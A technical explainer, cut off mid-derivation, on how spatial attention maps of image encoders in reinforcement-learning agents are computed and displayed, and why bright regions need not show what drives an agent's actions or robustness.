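# Spatial attention maps of vision encoders, and what they show about a reinforcement-learning agent's focus

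## What is a spatial attention map, and why look at one?

A spatial attention map is a heat map that shows where in an image one layer of a convolutional neural network, a kind of network common in image processing, responds most strongly. It is computed from the layer's activations. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) defined such maps for image classifiers and trained a small network to reproduce the maps of a larger, more accurate one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, later used the maps to study which parts of a camera image a trained system relies on.

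Watching a simulated robot walk doesn't show which parts of the camera image its controller uses. In Walker Walk, a task from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a two-legged figure moves in a vertical plane over a checkerboard floor, and a controller drives it with six numbers per step. Suppose the controller receives only small pictures from a simulated camera, and the robot walks well after training. The controller may be using the position of the legs and torso, but it may also be relying, at least in part, on the floor pattern.

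Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) published spatial attention maps for this task in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. In the caption, they describe the map as showing "where the agent focuses on in order to make a decision", and add that random cropping, a training technique, enables the agent to focus on the robot's body and ignore irrelevant details of the scene. These are strong claims to base on a heat map, and judging them takes some knowledge of how such an agent works.

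### From camera image to action

The agent is the whole system that receives observations, takes actions and learns to collect reward. In Walker Walk, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how upright and how high the torso is, and on how fast the figure moves forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, which is the total reward from an episode, cannot exceed 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), a later paper on the same software, describes a return below 800 as clearly sub-optimal. Because the reward depends only on the body's posture and motion, an agent gets the same reward for the same stride whether it relied on the knees or the floor tiles in the image.

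Agents for this task usually use an actor-critic design, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes. The policy (the "actor") chooses the action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. As the two learn together, the critic adjusts its estimates to fit the rewards received, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

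An encoder first turns the image into a short list of numbers, which the policy and the critic read instead of raw pixels. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical encoder with four convolutional layers. Each layer slides 32 small filters over its input, and each filter produces one number, called an activation, at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. The last convolutional layer therefore has 32 activations at each position, one per channel, and a spatial attention map pools their absolute values into a single number. The encoder's next layer mixes all positions into 50 numbers that no longer correspond to places in the image, so a heat map has to be computed from an earlier layer.

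The policy and the critic share the convolutional layers, but each has its own final 50-number layer. Only the critic's errors change the shared filters, because Yarats and colleagues found that also training them on the policy's signal hurt performance.

Researchers stack consecutive frames, three in this case, into one observation for the encoder, because a single frame does not show how fast anything moves. Each frame is 84 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so the encoder receives 63,504 numbers. A map computed from this stack covers all three moments, so a bright patch may mark where a foot was in an earlier frame.

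The random cropping mentioned in the caption happens during training. Laskin and colleagues render each frame at 100 by 100 pixels and cut out an 84 by 84 patch at a random position, using the same position for every frame in a stack to preserve the apparent motion. This slightly shifts the robot's place in the picture while the task stays the same. After 500,000 simulator steps, the return in Walker Walk was 918 with random cropping and 42 for the same learning algorithm without it.

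When they tested the crop's two effects separately, shifting the image brought the benefit and hiding its borders did very little, so the gain seems to come from variation in position. However, most crops will still contain some of the same checkerboard floor, and nothing in the procedure directly penalises an agent for using it.

### What a high return leaves open

A return of 918 means that the agent walks, but it doesn't show which features of the image the agent relies on. Some of those features may merely coincide with reward. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) named this problem observational overfitting, which occurs when an agent comes to depend on properties of the image that play no part in how the task works.

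Their example comes from the side-scrolling video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agents trained on 47 levels, with reward for horizontal progress, and then played 11 new ones. Song and colleagues made saliency maps, the general name for heat maps meant to show which parts of an input matter to a network. Theirs were a different kind from spatial attention maps. They highlighted the timer in the corner, the clouds and background textures. The obvious explanation for the clouds is that they drift backwards as the character runs forwards, so they track progress.

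The researchers also trained agents with everything except the scoreboard hidden, and these still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. The gain is real but modest, which suggests that the scoreboard was one of several features the agents relied on too heavily.

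A small linear model in the same paper shows why training reward cannot expose the problem. Let every observation contain the true state of the world twice, once in a form that stays the same in all levels and once in a scrambled form peculiar to the level. The best action can be worked out from either copy, and so from any blend of them:

action = α × (best action worked out from the constant copy) + (1 − α) × (best action worked out from the level's own copy)

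In the training level, both terms contain the same action, so every value of α earns the same return. Only α = 1 carries over to a new level, because any other value takes part of the action from an unscrambling rule that fits only the old level. Training does not move towards α = 1 by itself either. Song and colleagues show that in a simplified one-step version, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the level-specific part.

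Walker Walk is close to this one-level case because its floor and background look the same in every episode. Laskin and colleagues themselves note that the Control Suite is unsuitable for studying generalization, since it tests an agent in the environment where it trained. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) say that every change in the standard suite's images goes with a change in something relevant to the task, so the suite cannot measure whether an agent ignores irrelevant variation.

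The floor is not clearly irrelevant, though, so a map that is bright there does not prove a fault. The camera follows the robot, so the body stays near the middle of the picture while the checkerboard floor slides past at a rate that matches the robot's forward speed, which the agent is rewarded for. The tiles therefore give the agent sound information about its speed, as long as they are present. The floor is also where the feet make contact. When Stone and colleagues added video backgrounds to the suite, they kept the floor opaque in the walking tasks because they judged it relevant. The pattern on the floor, however, has no bearing on the physics.

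In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, Grigsby and Qi (2020) changed the appearance of control tasks without changing their physics, using new floors, backgrounds, colours, lighting and camera positions. One of their agents, trained with random crops, had an average return of 919 on the default scene and 31 when only the floor's appearance changed.

A spatial attention map is worth looking at because it may point to a dependence that the agent's return doesn't reveal, and making one takes only a single pass of an image through an existing network. In the Sonic study, a heat map pointed to such a dependence, and the experiments came afterwards.

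### Two meanings of "attention"

The word "attention" can cause confusion because it has more than one meaning. In one sense, it is a heat map that a researcher reads off a trained network. Zagoruyko and Komodakis use the word this way, for a set of spatial maps meant to capture where a network focuses to produce its output. They acknowledge that their activation-based version assumes that the absolute size of an activation can indicate its importance.

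Built-in attention, the other sense of the word, is a calculation inside the network. Echchahed and Castro describe the common form. The network uses the activations at each position to compute three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. It compares queries with keys to get a score for each pair of positions, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights and passes the result to later layers. A position with a weight of zero contributes nothing to that average.

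Deleting a spatial attention map does not change the agent's actions, whereas replacing built-in attention weights with equal ones generally does. This is because no part of the agent uses the map as input. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between saliency methods that researchers apply after the fact and agents that contain attention units.

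A map of built-in attention can look like a map of a layer's plain activations. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (2026), a paper on controlling robots from images, overlays both kinds on its camera pictures. The built-in attention map shows the weights with which the network pools the image.

### Response, dependence and robustness

Suppose a map for the walking robot is bright on the body and dark on the floor. It is easy to move from this observation to three different claims without separating them. The first is that the encoder responds strongly to the body and weakly to the floor. The second is that the policy's action depends on the body and not on the floor. The third, which people usually care about, is that the agent is robust, meaning it will keep walking when the floor changes.

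The map measures the encoder's activations, so it bears directly on response. Testing dependence requires an intervention, such as altering the floor in a single observation and comparing the agent's actions before and after. To test robustness, one has to let the agent walk whole episodes on the altered floor and compare the returns.

How strongly the encoder responds to a position may not match how much the policy depends on it. The policy's final layer may give almost no weight to a position where the activations are large. If the floor produces the same strong activations in every frame, they add a constant to the calculation and give the policy no information about what to do next. A weak activation can still change the action considerably if its weight is large.

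How much an agent's actions depend on the floor does not reliably predict how robust it is to a new floor. An agent may change its steps slightly on a new floor and still walk well, in which case its actions depend on the floor but its return hardly does. More worryingly, an agent whose actions barely depend on the floor in the training scene can still fail on another one, because filters that respond weakly to a checkerboard may respond strongly to gravel. A map made only from training images cannot reveal this, since it does not measure the response to gravel. Robustness also depends on the type of change, so an agent that copes with new lighting may fall over on a new texture.

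If the return collapses when only the floor's appearance changes, as it did for Grigsby and Qi, then the agent's actions must depend on how the floor looks, because the physics stayed the same. But the collapse does not prove that the agent had been drawing useful information from the checkerboard, since the new texture may have disturbed the encoder. Showing that a feature is useful for earning reward requires something more like the Sonic experiment, in which agents learned from the scoreboard alone.

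Current papers still sometimes conflate these claims. *WorldGuide* (2026), a paper on robot policies that take in images and language, reports that wall tiles, countertops and distant clutter receive minimal attention, and takes this to demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". (A distractor is scene content that changes the image but is irrelevant to the task.) These are built-in attention weights, so they are more closely connected to the robot's actions than a map of activations would be. But immunity means robustness to changes in the clutter, which low weights in a given set of scenes do not measure. Beylier and colleagues, more cautiously, hold that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses particular features. They therefore pair their saliency maps with tests of behaviour, such as recolouring the bricks in the Atari game Breakout and watching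 how the agent plays.

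## How is the map computed?

A spatial attention map pools a layer's C × H × W activations (C channels, each a grid with H rows and W columns) into a single H × W grid. Researchers combine the channels and colour the result in different ways, and these choices can determine which part of a scene looks important.

### Combining the channels

Write A_c(i, j) for the activation of channel c at row i and column j. Zagoruyko and Komodakis define three maps, using an exponent p greater than 1 wherever a power appears:

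- sum of absolute values: F(i, j) = Σ_c |A_c(i, j)|
- sum of p-th powers: F(i, j) = Σ_c |A_c(i, j)|^p
- maximum of p-th powers: F(i, j) = max_c |A_c(i, j)|^p

The absolute value matters only if activations can be negative. In the encoder code that Laskin and colleagues published (*encoder.py*), every convolutional layer is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other values unchanged, so taking absolute values afterwards has no effect. The Control Suite's original encoder used ELU, whose output can fall towards −1, and Yarats and colleagues replaced it with ReLU. With ELU, a unit with a strongly negative input would add almost 1 to the map. Reading the activations before the ReLU causes a similar problem, because a value of −5 adds 5 to the map although the next layer receives 0.

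A layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid is enough to compare the formulas. Let the channels be

A₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and A₂ = [[1, 0], [2, 1]].

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum of squares | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A larger p gives more weight to the highest activations. The top-left cell holds 50% of the total in the plain sum, 62.5% with squares and 82% with fourth powers. The two bottom cells tie in the plain sum, but squaring separates them, because one activation of 2 then counts for more than two activations of 1. In pictures of real networks, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that details of shape disappear as p grows. Taking the maximum goes further, since it uses only one channel at each position.

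The choice of formula can reverse which region looks brighter. Suppose a ball drives one channel to 8, a patch of floor drives 16 channels to 1 each, and all other activations are 0. Summing the activations gives 8 for the ball and 16 for the floor, so the floor looks brighter. Summing their squares gives 64 for the ball and 16 for the floor, so the ball does. A filter that responds mainly to one small object can therefore almost vanish from a map that sums or averages raw activations, even if the policy relies on it heavily.

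All these maps also discard information about which channel responded. A position where one filter responds to a foot looks the same as a position where another filter responds equally strongly to the edge of a tile. In the encoder for Walker Walk, the last convolutional layer outputs 39,200 activations, which the map reduces to 1,225 values.

To compare maps from different networks, Zagoruyko and Komodakis divide each map by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum map in the example becomes 0.82, 0, 0.41 and 0.41. Doubling every activation leaves these numbers unchanged, so the overall size of a network's activations doesn't affect the comparison. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report that dividing by the length is important when training one network to reproduce another's maps.

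### Mean and softmax

For their agents, Laskin and colleagues average the absolute activations over the channels and then apply a softmax over all positions. A softmax raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

M(i, j) = (1/C) Σ_c |A_c(i, j)|

S(i, j) = exp(M(i, j)) / Σ_(u,v) exp(M(u, v))

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula to examine encoders for video games.

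In the example, the mean map is [[2, 0], [1, 1]]. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, so the softmax gives about 0.53, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.20. The top-right cell has no activation in either channel but still gets 7%, because e to the power of zero is one. A non-zero value in a softmax map therefore does not show that the layer responded at that position.

The softmax keeps the cells in the same order but changes the contrast between them. It depends only on the differences between cells, so adding 5 to every cell of M leaves S unchanged, and a response that is equally strong everywhere has no effect on S. Multiplying every cell, however, changes S. If all activations double, M becomes [[4, 0], [2, 2]] and the softmax gives 0.78, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.10, which makes the encoder look much more focused.

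This sensitivity to scale is a problem because a layer's scale can change without changing the agent's behaviour. In an encoder with ReLU, doubling the weights and biases of the last convolutional layer and halving the weights that the next layer applies to its output leaves the agent's actions the same for every image, but makes its softmax map sharper. Laskin and colleagues describe the map of an agent trained without augmentation as highly concentrated at the forward knee, but larger activations could account for some of that concentration. Comparing the agents' unnormalised means would help to show whether they do.

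Whether the channels are averaged or summed affects the picture only if a softmax follows. The sum is C times the mean, where C is the number of channels, so without a softmax the two maps look identical once the colours are rescaled. A softmax makes the summed map far sharper than the averaged one. In a layer of 32 channels, for example, summing makes every difference between cells 32 times larger before the exponential is applied.

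Some networks have built-in attention that uses almost the same calculation. *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification* (2018), for instance, describes a layer that sums activations over channels, applies a softmax over positions and multiplies the activations by the result. The game-playing agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) also uses softmax weights to set how much each position contributes to a sum.

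### From numbers to colours

On a grid of realistic size, the softmax gives each cell only a small share of the total. If one cell in a 35 by 35 grid has a mean activation of 2 and the other 1,224 have zero, the active cell gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1,224), or about 0.6% of the total, and every other cell gets about 0.08%. On a 7 by 7 grid, a cell with the same activation would get 13%. On the larger grid, the active cell would need a mean activation of about 7.1 to get half of the total.

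If the colours ran from 0 to 1, the whole 35 by 35 map would look uniformly dark. The visible contrast comes from rescaling, usually with the smallest value in the map set to 0 and the largest to 1:

D(i, j) = (S(i, j) − min S) / (max S − min S)

After this step, the cell with 0.6% has the brightest colour and all the others have the darkest. Every rescaled map has a brightest spot unless it is completely flat. A layer whose mean activations run from 1.00 to 1.02 fills the same range of colours as one whose mean activations run from 0 to 2. Even an encoder with random weights produces a map with highlights, and in Stooke and colleagues' Breakout example, these fall mostly on the bricks.

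Rescaling doesn't undo the softmax either. In the 2 by 2 example, rescaling the mean map directly gives the bottom cells 0.5, halfway up the colour scale. Applying a softmax first gives them 0.27, or 0.12 if the activations double. Regions with a moderate response therefore look fainter, which makes the map look more selective.

Some researchers also clip the values. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, by Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), compares a new image encoder for robots with two existing ones, SigLIP and DINOv2, and describes the display settings in unusual detail. They clip their own encoder's map at the 50th and 98th percentiles, then raise the values to the power of 1.6. The clipping gives everything below the median the lowest colour, so about half of the picture is blank whatever the weights are. The power then lowers a value of 0.5 to 0.33. They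 apply neither step to the SigLIP map. For DINOv2, they colour the image by the main directions in which its features vary, and they warn that these colours can't be compared between images.

These maps have the same display problem, although they don't show pooled activations (the first two show built-in attention weights). Sharma and colleagues conclude that only their encoder consistently highlights the regions relevant to the task. They treated the encoders differently because each makes spatial information available in its own way. But some of the contrast in their encoder's maps comes from the clipping, and applying the same clipping to the SigLIP weights would show how much.

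If a figure compares several agents and each panel has its own colour scale, an agent with weak responses everywhere can look as focused as one with a strong peak. A common scale preserves this difference but may leave some panels nearly black. Printing both versions, each with a colour bar, takes little space.

Last comes the overlay. The map has fewer cells than the image has pixels, so researchers enlarge it, often with bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest cells. They then convert the values to colours and blend them with the image:

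picture = α × heat colours + (1 − α) × camera image

*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) follows these steps for another kind of saliency map, which it computes at only one in every five pixels to save time. The interpolation gives smooth, rounded patches that can look more precise than the data behind them. Blending the map with the image also makes the map's colours look brighter over a pale floor than over a dark one. Printing the map separately, without the image, avoids this.

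### How much of the image one cell covers

The patch of the input image that can affect one cell of a layer is called the cell's receptive field. Two settings determine its size: the width of the filters and the stride, which is the number of positions a filter moves between one output and the next. For a filter of width k and stride s, without padding:

new grid width = (old grid width − k) / s + 1, rounded down

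new receptive field = old receptive field + (k − 1) × spacing

Here the spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer below. It starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by its stride.

The published *encoder.py* has four layers of 3 by 3 filters, with a stride of 2 in the first layer and 1 in the others. Stooke and colleagues use strides of 2, 2, 2 and 1. Both encoders read images 84 pixels wide, and the formulas give these sizes (all grids and patches are square):

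| Layer | Grid, strides 2, 1, 1, 1 | Patch in pixels | Grid, strides 2, 2, 2, 1 | Patch in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 3 | 41 | 3 |
| 2 | 39 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | 37 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 35 | 15 | 7 | 31 |

In the 35 by 35 map, each cell covers a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, about 3% of the image. Neighbouring patches are offset by only 2 pixels, so they overlap heavily and one small object can light up a cluster of cells. A bright cell shows that something in its patch produced the response, but not where in the patch it was. Pixels near the middle of the patch usually have more influence because more paths through the layers connect them to the cell.

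The 7 by 7 map is much coarser. Each cell covers 31 by 31 pixels, or about 14% of the image. A cell over the walker's foot would also cover a lot of floor, so the map cannot show that the encoder responds to the foot and not to the ground beneath it. Stooke and colleagues chose the larger strides because the experiments ran much faster and used less memory, while performance stayed largely the same except for a small drop in one task. For Atari games, they use three layers with filters of width 8, 4 and 3 and strides of 4, 2 and 1. Each cell of the last layer then covers 36 by 36 pixels, an area many times larger than the ball in Breakout.

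The grid size also depends on the training method. Laskin and colleagues train some agents with random translation, which places the picture at a random position in a larger black frame. These agents read images 108 pixels wide, and their last layer has 47 by 47 cells. With 2,209 cells instead of 1,225, the same activation gets a smaller share of the softmax total, so raw softmax values from the two kinds of agent are not comparable.

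### Borders and alignment

Many convolutional networks pad their input with a border of zeros to stop the grid from shrinking at each layer. Cells near the edge then combine real pixels with these zeros, and a filter that detects contrast may respond to the boundary between them. This effect alone can produce a bright rim around a map. The black frame used in random translation can do the same, because it puts the picture's edge inside the encoder's input.

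The encoder in *encoder.py* has no padding, which avoids the artificial zeros but means that an object near the border can show up in fewer cells than one near the centre. A pixel near the centre lies in the patches of 49 to 64 cells of the last layer, while the top-left pixel lies in the patch of only one. The first layer, which has a stride of 2, also skips the last row and column of pixels.

Leaving out padding also creates an alignment problem. The top-left cell of the 35 by 35 grid covers pixels 1 to 15 in each direction, so its centre is at pixel 8. If a plotting program stretches the grid over the full 84 pixels, that cell's centre lands between pixels 1 and 2. The error always shifts cells outwards, and it grows from almost nothing in the middle of the image to 6 or 7 pixels at the edges. On the 7 by 7 grid, it is about 10 pixels at the left edge and 14 at the right. This hardly matters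 for a robot that stays in the middle of the picture, but it could put the highlight on the wrong object when a ball is near a wall. Placing each cell at the centre of its patch and leaving the margin blank corrects the error.

Cropping can also shift the overlay. As Grigsby and Qi note, agents trained on random crops of a larger image need a central crop when tested. For Walker Walk, a map drawn over the original 100-pixel image without allowing for this crop is off by up to 8 pixels.

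### Which layer to read

Zagoruyko and Komodakis computed maps at several depths of image classifiers and found that early layers responded to simple local contrasts, middle layers to distinctive parts such as eyes or wheels, and top layers to whole objects. In a network trained to recognise faces, the middle map was brightest around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top map covered the full face. Their top-level maps were blurry because they had only 7 by 7 cells.

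This pattern may not hold for a four-layer reinforcement-learning encoder. Each cell in the last layer of the Walker Walk encoder covers less than a fifth of the image's width, so it can respond to part of a leg or the corner of a tile, but not to a whole walker that extends beyond its patch. If the whole body is bright in the map, many cells are responding separately to local edges and colours.

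Laskin and colleagues compute the map from the last convolutional layer. This is a sensible default because all the image information that reaches the policy and the critic passes through that layer, whereas later filters may discard a strong response in an early layer. But the policy and the critic share these filters, so the map is the same for both and cannot show which of them uses a region.

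Grigsby and Qi instead average the channels of intermediate layers and don't mention a softmax. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* overlays activations from the second stage of a residual network, a deeper design whose layers are grouped into stages.

Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026), in *FOCUS*, plot "channel-averaged intermediate feature magnitudes" for a simulated robot arm. They chose forward activations partly because recording them during training adds little overhead, and they do not treat the maps as a formal explanation of the policy. Their encoder builds on ResNet-18, a standard residual network with four stages. The grid is eight times as wide in the first stage as in the last, so "intermediate" could refer to a wide range of resolutions. Maps from different papers can show quite different things even if both are called "spatial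 attention maps".

### Trails behind moving objects

The encoder reads several stacked frames at once, so a moving object can leave a trail of bright cells at its earlier positions, even though the overlay usually shows only the latest frame. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup, Grigsby and Qi saw bright zones behind the ball, which they attribute to past frames not shown in the figure.

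The length of a trail depends on the action repeat, the number of simulator steps for which the agent holds each action before it receives a new frame. Laskin and colleagues set it to 2 for Walker Walk and 8 for Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A stack of three frames therefore spans 4 simulator steps from the first to the last in Walker Walk, and 16 in Cartpole.

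A reader who can't see the earlier frames could easily mistake a trail for a response to the background. Printing all the frames next to the map usually makes clear which it is. Trails of this kind don't appear in the convolutional layers of agents that receive one frame at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones, such as those that Stooke and colleagues trained in 3D mazes.

### The procedure in full

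The pseudocode below follows the mean-and-softmax variant. Subtracting the maximum before taking exponentials leaves the result unchanged and prevents very large numbers.

```
input:  observation x, prepared exactly as for the agent
        layer L, colour limits lo and hi, opacity α

A ← activations of layer L for x, after the ReLU      (C × H × W)
for each position (i, j):
    M[i,j] ← mean over channels c of |A[c,i,j]|
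S ← exp(M − max(M))
S ← S / sum(S)
D ← (S − lo) / (hi − lo), limited to the range 0 to 1
E ← D enlarged, with each cell at the centre of its patch
output: α × colours(E) + (1 − α) × latest frame of x
```

With lo = min(S) and hi = max(S), every map gets its own colour scale. Fixed limits give several maps a common one.

To reproduce a published map, another researcher needs the trained weights, the observation itself and these settings:

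- **Input:** image size, cropping, scaling of pixel values, number of stacked frames and action repeat. (The published encoder divides pixel values by 255.)
- **Network:** filter widths, strides and padding, which together fix the grid and the receptive field.
- **Layer:** its position in the network, and whether the activations come from before or after the ReLU or a similar function.
- **Pooling:** sum, mean or maximum, and the exponent p.
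- **Normalisation:** softmax, division by length or none.
- **Colours:** the limits, any clipping or power, and whether all panels share one scale.
- **Overlay:** the method of enlargement, the alignment with the image and the opacity.
- **Selection:** how the researchers picked the observations in the figure, and from how many.

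## Does strong activation mean that a region matters to the decision?

A spatial attention map shows an agent's focus only if large activations indicate importance, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis call their implicit assumption. They support it with evidence from image classifiers, but their experiments don't test it directly, and simple algebra shows that it can't hold for every network. Whether it holds roughly for trained networks depends on how training sets the sizes of the weights.

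### Maps from accurate classifiers

In the middle layers of the face-recognition network, the eyes, nose and lips were brightest. These features help to tell faces apart, so the network plausibly relies on them. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also compared three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks classified 62%, 73% and 77.3% of the validation images correctly. The more accurate ones had peaks in their maps where the weakest had none, for example on the face of a wolf. Among all the networks they examined, the more accurate ones also tended to have bright regions that matched the predicted object better.

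If activation indicated importance, one would expect the maps to match the objects in the image, but this is a weak test, and no figure is reported for how well they match. In a photograph of a wolf, the wolf is usually both the most detailed thing in the picture and the right answer. A layer that merely responds to fur and sharp edges would therefore produce much the same map as a layer whose strongest responses drive the decision.

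### Students that copy a teacher's maps

Their main evidence comes from attention transfer, in which a small "student" network copies the maps of a larger "teacher" while learning to classify images. The student minimises

loss = classification loss + (β/2) Σ_j ‖s_j − t_j‖

Here s_j and t_j are the student's and the teacher's maps at the j-th pair of layers, each divided by its length, and ‖s_j − t_j‖ is the length of their difference. This distance is 0 if the two maps have the same shape and 1.41 if no cell is active in both. The constant β sets how much the copying counts. Only the student's weights change.

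Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested four pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. They compared copying the teacher's attention maps with copying its full activations and with knowledge distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's class probabilities. The table gives the median test error over five runs, in per cent.

| Student | Teacher | Student alone | Maps copied | Activations copied | Probabilities copied | Teacher's error |
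|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 16 layers | 16 layers, twice as wide | 8.77 | 7.93 | 8.51 | 7.41 | 6.31 |
| Residual, 16 layers | 40 layers, same width | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 8.39 | 6.58 |
| Residual, 16 layers, double width | 40 layers, double width | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.24 | 6.08 | 5.23 |
| Thin Network-in-Network | Wide Network-in-Network | 9.38 | 8.93 | 9.05 | 8.55 | 7.28 |

In the first pair, copying the maps closed about a third of the accuracy gap between student and teacher, and copying the full activations closed about a tenth. The formula for the map made little difference. Summing absolute activations gave an error of 7.99%, summing squares 7.93%, summing fourth powers 8.09% and taking the maximum 8.08%.

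The method also worked on larger images. On ImageNet, copying the maps of a 34-layer teacher lowered an 18-layer student's error from 30.4% to 29.3%, compared with 26.1% for the teacher. The student's error fell from 10.8% to 10.0% when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had not tuned any settings for this run. When they adapted the same two designs to photographs of indoor scenes, copying the maps reduced the student's error from 28.2% to 27.1%, and the student's maps came to look more like the teacher's.

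### Why a better student is not enough

These results show that the teacher's maps carry information that helps a smaller network learn. But the experiment doesn't change the teacher's input or computations, so it doesn't show that the bright regions cause the teacher's decisions.

Suppose the teacher distinguishes dogs from wolves only by the shape of their ears. A few of its filters respond weakly to ear shape, but many respond strongly to fur, so its map is bright all over the animal. A student that copies this map learns to respond to the animal and not to the grass. This probably helps it to classify, even though the teacher doesn't use its strongest activations to distinguish the two animals.

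The other columns of the table also suggest that a student's improvement is a poor measure of what the teacher's decision depends on. The map is computed from the full activations, so they contain everything in it, but copying them helped less than copying the map in all four pairs. This may be because a coarse summary is easier for a small network to match. Class probabilities contain no positions, but copying them helped more than copying the maps in two of the four pairs.

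Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried transferring gradient maps, which measure how much the teacher's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps come closer to measuring what matters to the decision, at least for small changes. Copying gradient maps reduced a thin network's error from 13.5% to 12.1%, while copying activation maps instead reduced it to 11.2%. The comparison is rough because these were single runs and the activation maps came from a different teacher, but it provides no evidence that the maps most closely tied to the output are the best ones to copy.

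### The weights that read the map's layer

As noted earlier, the effect of an activation depends on the weights that read it. In the Walker Walk encoder, each of the next layer's 50 numbers is a weighted sum over all channels and positions:

z_k = b_k + Σ_c Σ_(i,j) W_k,c(i, j) · A_c(i, j)

This layer has 1,960,000 weights W, one for each pairing of 39,200 activations with 50 outputs, and the map uses none of them. The map shows an activation of 10 as fifty times brighter than an activation of 0.2, but the first contributes nothing to z_k if its weight is 0, while the second contributes 6 if its weight is 30.

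Strong activations can also cancel. If two channels both have an activation of 5 at some position in a frame, and the next layer's weights are +1 for one and −1 for the other, their combined contribution to z_k is zero. A sum map still shows a bright spot of 10 there, because it adds absolute values. The difference between the channels may matter in other frames.

One could reasonably object that these weights are invented, and that a trained network is unlikely to respond strongly to things it never uses. How strong this objection is depends on how much freedom the weights have.

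### Rescaling a channel

In an earlier example, doubling a whole layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them sharpened the softmax map without changing the agent's behaviour. Doing the same to individual channels can change which region is brightest.

Take one channel, A = ReLU(w·x + b), where x is the patch of input that the filter sees, w the filter's weights and b its bias. Let v be any weight with which the next layer reads the channel. For every positive number c,

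ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = c · ReLU(w·x + b) = c·A

because multiplying by a positive number never changes whether a value lies above or below zero. If every weight that reads the channel is then divided by c, the next layer receives

(v/c) · (c·A) = v·A

as before. Everything after that is also unchanged, for every possible image. But in the map, the channel now counts c times as much. *Path-SGD* (2015), a paper on training methods, describes this property for individual units of ReLU networks. It also holds for linear units and for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. It doesn't hold for ELU.

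Now suppose a network has two channels. One responds only to the robot and the other only to the background, both with an activation of 1, and the output is their sum. They matter equally, since removing either the robot or the background lowers the output by 1. Multiplying one channel by 10 and the other by 0.1, and adjusting the reading weights to match, gives these networks:

| Network | Robot: activation × weight | Background: activation × weight | Output | Softmax map, robot | Softmax map, background |
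|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Robot channel enlarged | 10 × 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 | 2 | 99% | 1% |
| Background channel enlarged | 0.1 × 10 | 10 × 0.1 | 2 | 1% | 99% |

In all three, removing the background lowers the output by 1. Agents built on them would all behave the same way in every scene, including scenes with a new background. Yet one map seems to show an agent that ignores the background, and another seems to show an agent that looks only at the background. No rule that uses only the map could give the right answer for all three.

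Dividing the map by its length or rescaling its colours doesn't remove c, because these steps treat all channels alike. Multiplying each activation by the output's sensitivity to it removes c, but requires information from beyond the layer.

Rescaling can't produce every possible map, though. The new sum map is Σ_k c_k · |A_k(i, j)|, a weighted sum of the channels' existing grids. A position where every channel is zero stays at zero, and if all channels respond most strongly at the same position, no choice of scales will move the map's maximum.

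### Training does not pick scales at random

The best reply to this argument is that training is unlikely to produce the rescaled networks. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the weights going into each ReLU unit in a fixed relation to the weights coming out of it.

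The proof can start from the rescaling property itself, as Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics*. Let L be the training loss, w a unit's incoming weights (with the bias) and v its outgoing weights. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged:

L(c·w, v/c) = L(w, v) for all c > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

w · ∂L/∂w − v · ∂L/∂v = 0

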